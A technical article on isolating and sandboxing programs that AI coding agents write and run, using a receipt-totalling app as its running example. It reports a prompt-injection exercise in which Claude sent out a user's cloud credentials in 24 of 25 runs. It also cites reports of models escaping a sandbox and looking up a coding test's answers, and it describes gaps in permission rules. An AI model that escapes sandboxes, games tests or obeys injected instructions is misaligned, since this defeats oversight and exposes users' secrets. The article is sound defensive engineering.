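# Sandboxing and permission declarations for applications that AI agents generate and run

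## Generated applications and the protections they need

An AI agent is a language model with tools for writing files, running commands and calling online services. It can use these tools to write a small program and start it, and current products do this on a person's own computer, inside a chat window or on cloud servers. A generated application is a program that an agent has written and starts for the user, usually without anyone having read the code. The host is the software around the model that runs the agent, starts the application and shows the user any request for approval. It is sometimes called a harness or a runtime.

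Sandboxing means running a program inside enforced limits on what it can reach. A permission declaration is a machine-readable list of the access a program needs. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a technical guide, traces sandboxing's origins to IBM's CP/67 of 1968, which gave the users of a shared machine separate computing environments. Generated applications change who sets the limits. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, an agent's task has no developer to write an access policy, only a user who types a request in ordinary language and may know nothing about security.

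### From a request to a running program

Suppose someone keeps PDF receipts in a folder named Receipts and asks an agent to total them in a single currency. The agent writes an expense application that reads the Receipts folder, fetches exchange rates from one server and writes one spreadsheet. The application reads the PDFs with a library that the agent installs beforehand through a package manager, a tool that downloads and sets up published code. The application needs no other access, but by default it gets much more.

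*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent handles a similar task, putting next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The host first builds a prompt from the user's message, stored notes about the user and descriptions of the available tools. If the model's output contains a tool call, the host executes it and appends the result to the list of messages, which goes back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the host reaches a maximum number of steps. For the expense application, the calls might list the folder, open a receipt or two to check the layout, save the program to a file, run the package manager, start the program, and repair it after an error message.

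The model only proposes a call, and ordinary software executes it, so the host can intervene before the call has any effect. An effect is anything running code does outside its own memory, such as writing a file or opening a connection. But the host can intervene only once per call. One short command starts the expense application, and once the host allows it, the application opens files and makes connections by itself. If an approved command starts other programs, such as an install script inside the PDF library, those programs produce transitive effects, which do not appear in the command's text.

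The operating system is better placed, because every file access and every connection passes through it. The host chooses how the application starts and what it receives at the start. The user supplies the request and the account under which everything runs, and sometimes allows or refuses an action or a set of permissions in a dialog called an approval screen.

### What a process keeps apart and what it shares

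A process is a running program with its own private memory. If the expense application corrupts its memory and crashes, the host keeps running because it is a separate process. To do anything beyond computing in its own memory, such as opening a file, starting another program or sending network traffic, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against the identity of the process and any rules that apply to it. Private memory does not affect that check, which is why AI Engineer describes it as a useful boundary "but not an authority boundary".

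The expense application gets its identity from the host, the program that starts it. On Linux, the host calls fork to copy its own process, and the copy calls execve to replace the host's program with the application. The application starts with fresh memory, but it normally keeps the host's user ID and group memberships, any environment variables the host passes on, and any open files or connections that the host did not mark for closing. If one of those variables contains a password for an online service, the application has the password too.

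Ambient authority is access that a program has merely because it runs under the user's account, without anyone having granted it for the task. The program only has to name a file, and the kernel opens it if the account has permission. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace this to the lists that most systems attach to each resource, showing who may use it. Somebody has to keep those lists current, and processes start and end constantly while the set of users changes less often, so the lists name user accounts. The kernel then treats every process under an account as that user, and if it works only from such lists, it cannot distinguish the expense application from the user's text editor. Linux and other systems can now restrict a single process, but somebody has to apply the restrictions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) includes the leakage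 of ambient authority among the risks that come from how people build and deploy an agent and that require no hostile input.

In the simplest arrangement, the host starts the application as its own process under the user's account. A crash in the expense application then does not crash the host, but the application can read every file that the user can, including the Receipts folder, tax returns and the private keys that log the user in to other machines. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, similarly runs extensions, the add-ons that third parties write for it, in a separate component. According to VS Code's *Extension Host*, this component prevents a misbehaving extension from slowing down start-up or the interface. *Extension runtime security* states that the component has all the permissions of the editor itself, so an extension can read and write files, make network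 requests and run other programs.

Even the reassuring half of that profile covers only some accidents. According to the Linux manual page *kill(2)*, a process may send signals to another process that has the same user ID, and one of those signals ends the recipient. Code written to stop the host would therefore succeed. Code that merely uses up the machine's memory can also bring down the host, unless the host sets resource limits.

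The opposite of ambient authority is least privilege, the principle that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder formulated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adapts it to agents: an agent's privileges should depend on its current task rather than its permanent identity, and any increase should require explicit authorisation. This is easy for the expense application, whose needs can be stated in one sentence, but harder for an agent whose tasks vary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) discusses an attack on a coding assistant with access to GitHub, a service that stores code. A credential limited to reading one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task, fixing a failing build,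 requires write access, and the one after that may require another repository. Someone or something has to widen the limits each time, and the benefit of tight limits depends on how carefully that is done.

### Four sources of harm

Ordinary bugs can cause harm without an attacker. The expense application might overwrite an older spreadsheet with its totals, or loop forever on a damaged PDF. Engineers still call such a program "untrusted", which means that it is run with precautions and doesn't imply that its author is malicious or careless.

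Code can also work as written but access more than its task needs. If the agent notices that some receipts are missing, it might have the application search the whole home folder for PDFs, which could make the total more accurate. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The agents were choosing among existing tools, so the test is only indirect evidence about the code that agents write. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more ways around restrictions, including restrictions that nobody thought to write down. If that is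 right, better models will reduce the harm from mistakes but not necessarily the harm from excessive access.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. While building the expense application, the agent may open a receipt to check the layout or read the PDF library's documentation, and text planted in either can lead it to write code that serves the attacker. The finished application contains no language model, so text hidden in a receipt cannot instruct it. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tried a version of this attack by sending an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt. Along with routine steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

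That number is so high partly because the instruction arrived through the user, and the model's defences rely on what the user seems to want. Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks in one benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) concludes that better detection lowers these risks but doesn't remove them, so explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority, whatever someone has persuaded the model to do.

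The PDF library is the fourth source. The user does not know its authors, and installing it can run their code before the application starts. The library then runs inside the application's process with all of the application's access. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills (third-party add-ons) for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The text in a package is also a risk. Anthropic warns that any outside resource can be used both to run code and to inject a prompt, and that the usual checks on packages, such as verifying signatures and fixing the version, address only the code.

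It is hard to say how often any of this happens. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by Docker, which sells sandboxing products, lists at least ten publicly documented incidents across six AI coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026. It doesn't count uneventful sessions, so it gives no rate. Some protections work regardless of the cause, so a host builder can add them without knowing the rate. For example, if a credential never enters the sandbox, then user carelessness, unexpected model behavior or an attack can't expose it from there.

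### Three protections that are easy to confuse

Crash isolation keeps an application from stopping the host or other applications when it fails or uses too many resources. Running the application in a separate process provides part of this isolation.

Permission isolation is an enforced limit on which files, network addresses, devices and secrets an application can reach. The boundary, or sandbox, is the mechanism that enforces this limit, and it may be a set of operating-system rules or a whole virtual machine. With a suitable boundary, an expense application cannot open the user's tax returns, whatever its code contains and whoever influenced it.

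A capability declaration, or manifest, is a machine-readable list of the access that the application supposedly needs. The name is slightly misleading, because Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, proves the right to use the object it names. A declaration only requests access, and the grant is the access the application actually receives, including its scope and duration.

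Products often combine these protections, but any of them can exist without the others. VS Code's extensions have some crash isolation but no permission isolation. The command-line sandbox of Bike4Mind, a small AI product, restricts what commands can reach but, according to Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox*, does not limit their processor or memory use. Extensions for Docker Desktop, an application for managing containers, declare in their metadata which programs they install on the user's machine. Docker's *Extension security* notes that this list does not restrict which programs they can run, and that they run with the user's own permissions.

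| | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Crash isolation | A crash in the expense application that would take the host down; with resource limits, a runaway loop as well | Reading or sending any file the user can open; overwriting the wrong spreadsheet |
| Permission isolation | Opening files outside the grant or contacting other servers, whether through a bug, an injected instruction or a bad library | Misuse of access inside the grant, such as false totals in the spreadsheet; exhausting memory, unless separate limits exist |
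| Capability declaration | Nothing by itself, though a host can build a boundary from it | Any access missing from the list |
| Approval screen | The start of an application that the user refuses | Anything the application does after the user agrees |

The table includes the approval screen because people often mistake it for a boundary. The screen records consent but enforces nothing by itself. If the user refuses, the host does not start the program. But once the user has clicked "Allow" under a line about the Receipts folder, the application can read whatever the boundary lets it read, or everything the user can read if there is no boundary. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also names this kind of control, calling it a "prescript", meaning a rule to follow before access that creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is necessary. That judgement can be valuable,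 provided that the screen describes the access correctly. Approval also does not change an existing boundary. VS Code's security guidance states that approving a command does not expand what the sandbox lets the command reach.

Hosts that check commands against written rules have a related gap. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, describes a rule that forbids Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from reading the folder with the user's login keys. The rule blocks the agent's file-reading tool but not a shell command that prints the same file, and it would not block the expense application either. To block those, the user needs the operating-system sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, this sandbox is off by default and covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools run outside it and follow the written rules instead, while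 certain helper programs run outside it with the user's full access. For users who want all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

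## Keeping a failing application from stopping its host

A host builder first has to decide where the generated code runs. The host could load the expense application into its own process as a thread, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the host's own and shares its memory. Threads start quickly and exchange data easily. But if the PDF library writes to an invalid memory address, the operating system ends the whole process, including the host. Web browsers had this weakness around 2006. According to *Multi-process Architecture*, a design document for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, one bug in a rendering engine or plug-in could crash the browser and every open tab. Chromium's developers therefore moved web pages into separate processes.

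A host can also run the application in a container, which is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the system, or in a virtual machine, which runs a second operating system with its own kernel.

| Failure | Thread in the host | Separate process | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The application crashes | Can end the host | Ends only the application | Ends only the application | Ends only the application |
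| It leaks memory | Uses up the host's own memory | Uses up the machine's memory, unless the host sets a limit | The same, but one limit can cover all its processes | Cannot use more than the memory assigned to the virtual machine |
| It loops forever | The host often cannot stop it safely | The host can end it | The host can end the whole group | The host can switch off the virtual machine |
| It leaves child processes running | They can outlive the thread | They can outlive the process | They end with the container | They end with the virtual machine |
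| It triggers a kernel crash | The whole machine stops | The whole machine stops | The whole machine stops | Normally only the inner system stops |

For a small program that reads PDFs, a separate process with limits protects the host from the likely accidents. A virtual machine mainly adds protection against kernel failures, but it still shares hardware with the host. AI Engineer warns, for example, that a virtual machine that constantly forces data to disk can also burden the host's disk.

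### Starting the application and exchanging messages

The host has to set limits before any generated code runs. If it applies a memory limit after starting the application, the application may already have started a child process that the limit does not cover. The Open Container Initiative, which publishes standards for container software, separates creating a container from starting it. The software must apply every configured setting before the program runs, and must not create the container if it cannot apply them all. A host builder can use the same rule for a plain process by having the host refuse to start the application when a limit is missing.

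Once the application is in its own process, it can no longer change the host's variables, so the two exchange messages through a pipe or a similar channel. The expense application only has to report how many receipts it has read, whether it has finished and what went wrong. The host should accept only those messages and check their length and format, because any other message could come from a bug or an attacker. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes a stricter check, in which the browser process can compare a request from a page's process with the site that the process belongs to, and refuse a request for another site's data.

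Even when an application runs in a separate process, it can crash or hang its host through the channel that connects them. If the application prints an endless error message and the host stores all of it, the host runs out of memory. If the host stops reading, the pipe fills up and the application stalls. The host should therefore keep reading but store only a fixed amount of output. It should also set a time limit whenever it waits for a reply, so that a hung application doesn't hang the host too.

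### Limits on memory, processor time, disk space and processes

On Linux, a kernel feature called control groups can count the resource use of a group of processes together, while other limits apply to each process separately. This matters if the PDF library starts helper programs, because ten processes with a 512 MB limit each can use 5 GB between them. AI Engineer lists the following settings, among others.

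| Resource | Linux setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the group | `memory.max` | The kernel tries to free memory, then ends processes in the group |
| Share of the processor | `cpu.max` | The application runs more slowly |
| Total processor time | `RLIMIT_CPU` | The process receives a signal and may then be ended by force |
| Number of processes | `pids.max` | Attempts to start another process fail |
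| Disk space | Quotas on blocks and inodes | Writes fail |

Disk use needs two quotas, one on space and one on inodes (the records that describe files), because a disk can run out of inodes while it still has free space. A program that creates millions of tiny files would exhaust the inodes first. A cap on the size of each file doesn't prevent a program from using up either the space or the inodes.

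If the expense application starts at 112 MB and a bug makes it leak 20 MB a second, it reaches a limit of 512 MB after 20 seconds, and the kernel ends it. Without a limit, on a machine with 8 GB free, the leak would use up the memory in just under seven minutes. The kernel would then have to end some process to recover memory, and that process might be the host.

Raising the limit to 1,024 MB would not repair the leak; the application would just run for 45.6 seconds instead of 20. But a limit that is too low can stop a healthy run, for instance when one receipt is a large scan, so the builder should measure a few normal runs before choosing the limit. Linux also offers a softer threshold, `memory.high`, above which the kernel slows the group's processes and reclaims memory. A host that detects when memory use passes this threshold can record which receipt the application was reading.

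### Detecting hangs and stopping child processes

Crashes are easy to detect because the operating system notifies the parent when a process ends. The parent gets no such notification when a process hangs, because the process still exists. If the expense application loops on a damaged PDF, it soon reaches its limit on processor time, but it may never reach that limit if it is waiting for an exchange-rate server that never answers, because waiting uses almost no processor time.

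A watchdog covers both cases. It is a timer in the host that the application must reset by sending messages. If the timer runs out, the host treats the application as hung. The messages should depend on progress, because a background thread that sends "still running" every second will continue even if the main thread is stuck waiting forever. The expense application could instead send a message after each receipt, with the timer set longer than the slowest legitimate receipt takes. A faulty loop might still report the same receipt repeatedly, so the host also needs a deadline for the whole run.

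Early versions of Chrome relied partly on the user to keep a failing web application from stopping the browser. Chromium Blog (2008) describes a task manager that shows each web application's resource use and lets the user end one that has stopped responding, without restarting the browser.

Ending the application's main process may not end the programs it started. If the PDF library has launched a separate converter, for example, that program can keep using memory and writing files. The host should place the application and all its descendants in one control group and stop the whole group. systemd, the service manager on many Linux systems, can do this. It first asks the processes to stop, which gives them time to close files, and then forcibly ends any that remain. If someone configures it to stop only the main process, the children can survive. Chromium's Windows sandbox avoids the problem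 for web pages by forbidding their processes to start children, according to Chromium's *Sandbox*. That would also suit the expense application if its PDF library needs no helper programs.

### Restarting with growing delays

A restart helps when the cause of a failure is temporary, such as an unavailable server. Growing delays give the cause time to pass and keep a broken application from restarting continuously. For the leaking application, suppose the host allows five restarts, after delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. There are then six runs of 20 seconds each, and the host gives up after

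6 × 20 + (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 120 + 31 = 151 seconds,

ignoring start-up time. All six runs fail in the same way, because the bug is in the code.

A host can also stop restarting an application that crashes too many times within a set period. *Extension host (role: retrieval) crash loop*, a user's bug report about the code editor Cursor, quotes a warning that a component had terminated "3 times within the last 5 minutes". The component crashed about a second after starting, on every launch of one project, while the chat panel stayed on its loading message. If the host stopped the expense application at its third crash within five minutes, it would give up after 63 seconds. But if the application leaked only 1 MB a second, each run would last 400 seconds, and it would never crash three times within five minutes. Under this rule alone, the host would restart it indefinitely, so the host also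 needs a limit on total restarts.

When a page crashes, Chromium shows an error image and starts a new process only when the user reloads the page. A host running generated code can also report the failure to the agent so that it can repair the code. The agent then needs to know the cause, for example that the application hit its memory limit after 20 seconds, because with only an exit code it might fix the wrong thing.

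### Recovering files after a failure

The kernel can end the application at any moment, including halfway through writing the spreadsheet. A restart clears the application's memory but leaves the files as they were, so restarting can do more damage than the crash. Suppose the application adds a row after each receipt, gets through 40 receipts before each crash, and starts again from the first receipt. After six runs, the spreadsheet contains 240 rows for 40 receipts, and the total is six times what it should be.

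An atomic write prevents a crash from leaving a single file half-written. To update a spreadsheet, for example, the application writes the complete new version to a temporary file in the same folder, asks the operating system to flush it to disk, and renames it over the old one. On ordinary Linux and macOS disks the rename happens in one step, so anyone who opens the spreadsheet finds either the whole old version or the whole new one. The application needs permission to create a second file in the folder, so a grant limited to the spreadsheet is not enough. Alternatively, the application can write to a private scratch folder, and the host can move the finished file into place after checking its path, type and size, although these checks do not show whether the spreadsheet's totals are correct.

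Installing the PDF library changes many files, and an installation that fails halfway can leave a mixture of old and new ones. A snapshot records the earlier state so that the host can return to it (rollback). Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a small prototype that allows read-only commands, blocks a list of destructive ones and copies the project folder before running any others. If the command exits with an error, the prototype restores the copy. It did so in all 20 tests with deliberately caused failures. An installation in a 250 MB project took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mostly because of the copying. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times imply 39%. More seriously, the prototype relies on the command's exit code to detect failure, so if the expense application writes false totals and exits normally, the prototype discards the snapshot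 and keeps the totals.

Copying files also leaves out the memory of running programs. If an agent keeps working after a rollback that restores only the files or only the process, the data in the process's memory may no longer match the files on disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that restores both together. At each checkpoint, it freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top for later writes. It also makes a frozen copy of the process, which initially shares the original's memory. To roll back, it switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. The new process receives no commands until both steps are complete.

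Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on recorded searches in which an agent tried different repairs to real software and returned to earlier states about 28 times per search. On average, a checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds and a rollback took 1.86. The system made checkpoints while the agent waited for the model's next output. E2B, a sandbox that saves whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 425 for a rollback on the same kind of workload. DeltaBox is faster partly because, on average, only 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data change between steps. DeltaBox's developers took these measurements themselves, on their own server. A one-second snapshot would be fast enough for a single expense application, but the extra speed matters when an agent tries many versions of a program and discards most of them.

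DeltaBox does not cover files outside the task's repository, so a spreadsheet saved elsewhere would keep the application's changes after a rollback. Rollback can also erase someone else's work, such as a correction the user makes to a cell while the application is running. *Aegis OS* (2026) presents a system that restored 200 corrupted code files in 8.68 milliseconds and merges changes from several writers. With merging switched off, the system silently overwrote the other writer's edits in all ten trials. A host without merging should at least check whether the file has changed since the snapshot and ask the user before replacing it.

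### Effects that rollback cannot reverse

Rollback restores only the state that the snapshot recorded. As Yan puts it, an HTTP request "cannot be 'un-sent'" by restoring files. The expense application can safely repeat its only request, which fetches exchange rates. But the user might later ask it to email the spreadsheet to an accountant. If the application sends the message and crashes before recording that, a restart sends the message again, and six runs could produce six emails. Rolling back makes duplicate emails more likely because it also removes any local record that the message was sent.

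If the connection fails after the mail service has accepted a request, the host gets only a timeout, which doesn't show whether the message was sent. AI Engineer recommends giving each operation a fixed identifier, so that a service that supports this can detect and ignore repeats. Otherwise the host should check with the service whether the operation succeeded before trying again. Sometimes a second action can counteract the first, for example by shutting down a rented server that the application started by mistake. The second action can also fail, and some effects can't be undone, such as the accountant having read an email.

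Delaying the irreversible step is therefore safer. The application can prepare the email, and the host can send it once the run has finished and the spreadsheet has passed its checks. This works only if the application's permissions give it no other way to send messages.

### Crash isolation with and without restricted permissions

Chromium and Visual Studio Code both separate the main program from less reliable code, but give that code very different access. On desktop computers, Chromium runs pages from different sites in different processes, which limits the effect of a crash or hang. It also restricts what those processes can do, using different operating-system mechanisms on macOS, Linux and Windows. On Windows, a page's process has almost no rights to open existing files, so the browser process opens most of what the page's process needs and passes it on.

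According to Chromium's documentation for Windows, the sandbox could prevent excessive use of processor time, memory and disk traffic but "currently does not". A page without access to the user's documents might still slow the machine down. Separate processes also use more memory, so when too many are open, Chromium starts putting tabs from the same site into shared processes, where one crash affects several tabs. In its single-process mode, used mainly for testing and on some older Android devices, the browser has no sandbox, and a crash in the code that displays pages crashes the whole browser.

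VS Code runs its add-ons, called extensions, in a separate component called the extension host, without giving each one its own process. The documentation lists local, web and remote extension hosts, each of which can run several extensions, so one faulty extension can interrupt the others. In *STM32Cube Debug Core constantly causes the Extension Host to crash*, a user of VS Code 1.133.0 reports repeated crashes, with a single extension named in the logs as the cause.

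Since extensions run with the editor's permissions, Microsoft relies partly on checks before installation. According to VS Code's security documentation, users have had to confirm since version 1.97 that they trust a third-party publisher when they first install one of its extensions. Microsoft's marketplace also scans each package for malware and observes its behaviour in a virtual machine. The agent wrote the expense application a minute ago, so it has no publisher or marketplace listing for a host to check.

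## Choosing a boundary for files and system access

When the publisher gives no basis for trusting the expense application, the host has to limit what the application can reach. Several kinds of boundary can do this, and they differ in which software enforces the limits and how much the application still shares with the host. A bug in any shared part can let the application past the boundary.

| Boundary | What enforces it | What the application still shares with the host |
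|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The host's kernel | The kernel, and every file the rules leave open |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel, and any folders the host mounts |
| Kernel in user space (gVisor) | A separate program that answers system calls | The host's kernel, through a smaller set of calls |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The processor's virtualization features and a monitor program | The hardware, the monitor and any shared folders |
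| WebAssembly | The runtime that executes the code | Usually the host's process, and the functions the host supplies |
| Language isolate | The language engine | The engine and its process |
| Sandboxed browser frame | The browser | The browser, and the messages the surrounding page accepts |

### Operating-system rules

Here the application remains an ordinary process. The kernel checks its system calls against a set of rules as well as the user's normal file permissions.

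On macOS the mechanism is called Seatbelt. The host starts the application with `sandbox-exec` and a profile, a list of rules such as "deny writing to any path that matches this pattern". The kernel applies the profile to the application and everything it starts. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome and the main coding agents still use it. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026) explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor chose it over three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, which could have given programs written by an agent Cursor's trusted status. Containers would have run only Linux programs. Virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

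Linux offers separate mechanisms, and the host has to combine them:

- Bubblewrap is a tool that gives a process its own view of the file system. The host chooses which folders appear in that view and whether the process can write to them. A folder that the host leaves out does not exist for the application.
- Landlock lets a process hand the kernel a list of the folders it may read or write. The process cannot loosen the list afterwards.
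- Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can forbid a dangerous call entirely but can't distinguish one file from another, because the call contains only the memory address of the file's name and the filter cannot read that memory.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that decides cases the fixed rules cannot settle. For example, the supervisor can withdraw network access when the application moves from installing packages to running them. A program might change a value in its memory after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel uses it, so Sandlock leaves file paths to Landlock. When the application opens a network connection that needs checking, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Sandlock allowed and refused access as configured in all ten of its developers'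 checks. Those checks covered ordinary requests, and Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks on the kernel itself.

### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

A container combines a restricted view of the system with resource limits, a seccomp filter and a packaged set of files called an image. The application sees the files in the image and any folders the host adds. Its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that the application can trigger may expose the whole machine.

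gVisor, developed by Google, reduces that exposure with a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles the application's system calls itself and makes a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. Some software runs more slowly this way or depends on details that gVisor reproduces imperfectly. Wang and Zheng mention build tools as an example.

Firecracker is a program that starts very small virtual machines, often called microVMs, and relies on the processor to keep their memory separate from the host's. If the expense application exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel, it gains control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it would also have to exploit a flaw in Firecracker or the hardware.

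A strong boundary doesn't make up for overly broad permissions. If the host shares the user's whole home folder with the virtual machine, the application can read any tax returns stored there without attacking a kernel.

Virtual machines also differ in how well ordinary tools work inside them. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 capability tests on five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. The tests measured usability rather than containment, and the products have different purposes, so a lower score does not mean a weaker boundary.

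### WebAssembly, language isolates and browser frames

WebAssembly is an instruction format that a runtime, such as Wasmtime, translates into machine code. A WebAssembly program can address only the memory the runtime gives it. It cannot make system calls and can only call functions the host supplies. If the host supplies only a function that reads PDFs from the Receipts folder, the program has no function for opening a tax return in another folder. However, the runtime usually shares a process with the host, so a bug in the runtime can expose the host's memory. The PDF library would also have to be available in WebAssembly form, which rules out libraries that start helper programs.

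Language isolates separate programs that run in the same language engine. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, can run several programs in one process, each with its own memory. Isolates start quickly because they need no new process. But a bug in the engine can expose one program's data to another, and an engine crash ends every program in the process.

A sandboxed frame is a web page inside another page, marked with the HTML attribute `sandbox`. The browser blocks scripts, forms and pop-ups in the frame unless the outer page allows them. It also treats the frame as a foreign site, so the frame can't read the outer page or that page's stored data. A chat product could run the expense application in such a frame. The outer page would ask the user to select the receipts, pass their contents into the frame and receive a table back. However, if the frame comes from the same site as the outer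 page and is allowed both to run scripts and to keep that site's identity, its code can remove its own restrictions. Hosts therefore usually serve generated pages from a separate domain.

### Start-up time and running speed

Wang and Zheng measured how long Sandlock and Docker take to start a trivial program. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) compares Wasmtime with Firecracker using a function that does nothing.

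| Boundary | Start-up time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp (Sandlock) | About 6 ms, of which 5 ms is overhead | `/bin/echo`; median of 20 runs after a warm-up; AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, 8 GB of memory, Linux 6.18 |
| Docker container | About 44 times as long, or roughly 260 ms | The same |
| Wasmtime | 5.6 ms | Average for an empty function |
| Firecracker, configured in advance | 30.1 ms | The same function, until the software inside the virtual machine reports that it is ready |
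| Firecracker, from the beginning | 94.1 ms | The same |

The measurements in the two papers come from running different programs, so they are only roughly comparable. Wang also works for the company that publishes Sandlock. Wang and Zheng give about 200 ms for gVisor and about 30 ms for bubblewrap and a similar tool, but they don't report the test conditions, so these figures are useful only as orders of magnitude.

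Whether these differences matter depends on how often the host starts a sandbox. An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute would spend about 0.15 seconds of each minute waiting for Sandlock to start, 2.8 seconds for Firecracker booted from scratch, or 7.8 seconds for Docker. The expense application starts once per request, after the model has spent much longer writing it, so a user would hardly notice any of these delays.

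A sandbox that starts quickly may still run code slowly. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels*, an image-processing function took 149.09 ms to execute in Wasmtime and 101.20 ms in Firecracker. An application that processes hundreds of scanned receipts in Wasmtime could lose more time during the run than it saved at the start. Sandlock had no measurable effect on the speed of Redis, a database, whereas Docker reduced it to about 76% of normal.

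Loading packages and data can take longer than setting up the boundary. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 15,000 public and model-written scripts to prepare a set of snapshots, each with different packages already loaded. It reports start-up times 3 to 22 times shorter than those of existing approaches with the same storage, and total run times 1.3 to 3.3 times shorter. For the expense application, a suitable snapshot would already have a PDF library loaded.

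### One read and one write through the boundary

Suppose the host runs on Linux and uses Landlock to let the expense application read the system libraries, its own program files and the Receipts folder, and read and write a private scratch folder.

The host applies the Landlock rules between `fork` and `execve`, while the copied process still runs the host's code. The copy closes any open files that the application should not have and passes the rules to the kernel. The rules stay in force after `execve`, so the generated code never runs without them.

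The application now tries to open `Receipts/hotel.pdf` for reading. The kernel follows the path to the file and checks both the user's ordinary permissions and the Landlock rules. Both allow the request, so the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that the application uses to read the file. Landlock does not check those reads. The host therefore has to close its own files before the application starts, because any descriptor the application inherited would continue to work.

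If a bug or a planted instruction makes the application try to open `Documents/tax-return.pdf`, the ordinary check succeeds because the user owns the file, but the Landlock check fails and the application gets a "permission denied" error. If the host had used bubblewrap and left out the Documents folder, the error would be "no such file".

The host should tell the agent which limit caused the error. When Cursor's developers tested their sandbox, agents often repeated a blocked command unchanged. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that agents recovered much better once the output showed which restriction had blocked the command.

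The application writes the spreadsheet atomically in the scratch folder, where the rules let it create and rename files. The host then moves the finished file to the place the user chose. If the application tried to save the spreadsheet in the Receipts folder, the kernel would block the write, because the application has read-only access there.

Suppose the PDF library starts a separate converter for scanned pages. The converter inherits the application's rules and can add restrictions but not remove any, so the boundary also covers what the converter does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the same behavior in Claude Code's sandbox.

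Programs that were already running don't inherit the sandbox's restrictions. If the application can send requests to a background service, the service carries them out with its own access. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that access to Docker's control channel effectively gives access to the host system. A boundary therefore has to restrict channels to such services as well as files. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block these channels.

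Paths cause a subtler problem, because the file behind a path can change. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation of a code editor with a built-in agent, explains that the user approves a path, but the system grants access to a particular file or folder. If something replaces the folder with a link to another one after the user approves the path, the system may grant access to a folder the user didn't approve. To prevent this on Linux, Zed opens the folder in advance and keeps it open. Zed cannot guarantee the same protection for folders on a Windows drive accessed through Windows Subsystem for Linux, although its developers could not exploit the weakness in their tests.

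### Default rules in current coding agents

Coding agents apply default rules to the commands they run, and a generated application started as one of those commands gets the same rules. The table compares the rules in Claude Code (with its sandbox switched on), Cursor, Zed and OpenAI's Codex. The rules for Codex come mainly from *Agent approvals & security* and those for Cursor from *Terminal*.

| Agent | Can read | Can write | Protected from writing |
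|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The whole computer, except folders the user denies | The working directory | Claude Code's own settings files |
| Codex | Most of the file system | The workspace and temporary folders | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Cursor | The file system | The workspace and temporary folders | Most of the `.cursor` configuration folder |
| Zed | Most of the file system | Open project folders and a temporary location | The `.git` folder and related Git data |

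(Git is the version-control system that most programmers use. Its `.git` folder holds a project's history and settings.)

All four agents restrict writing far more than reading. That suits software development, where compilers and libraries are scattered across the disk. But under these defaults the expense application could read the user's tax returns, and only network limits could stop it from sending them elsewhere. Anthropic states that files containing cloud credentials and login keys can be read by default, and recommends denying access to them.

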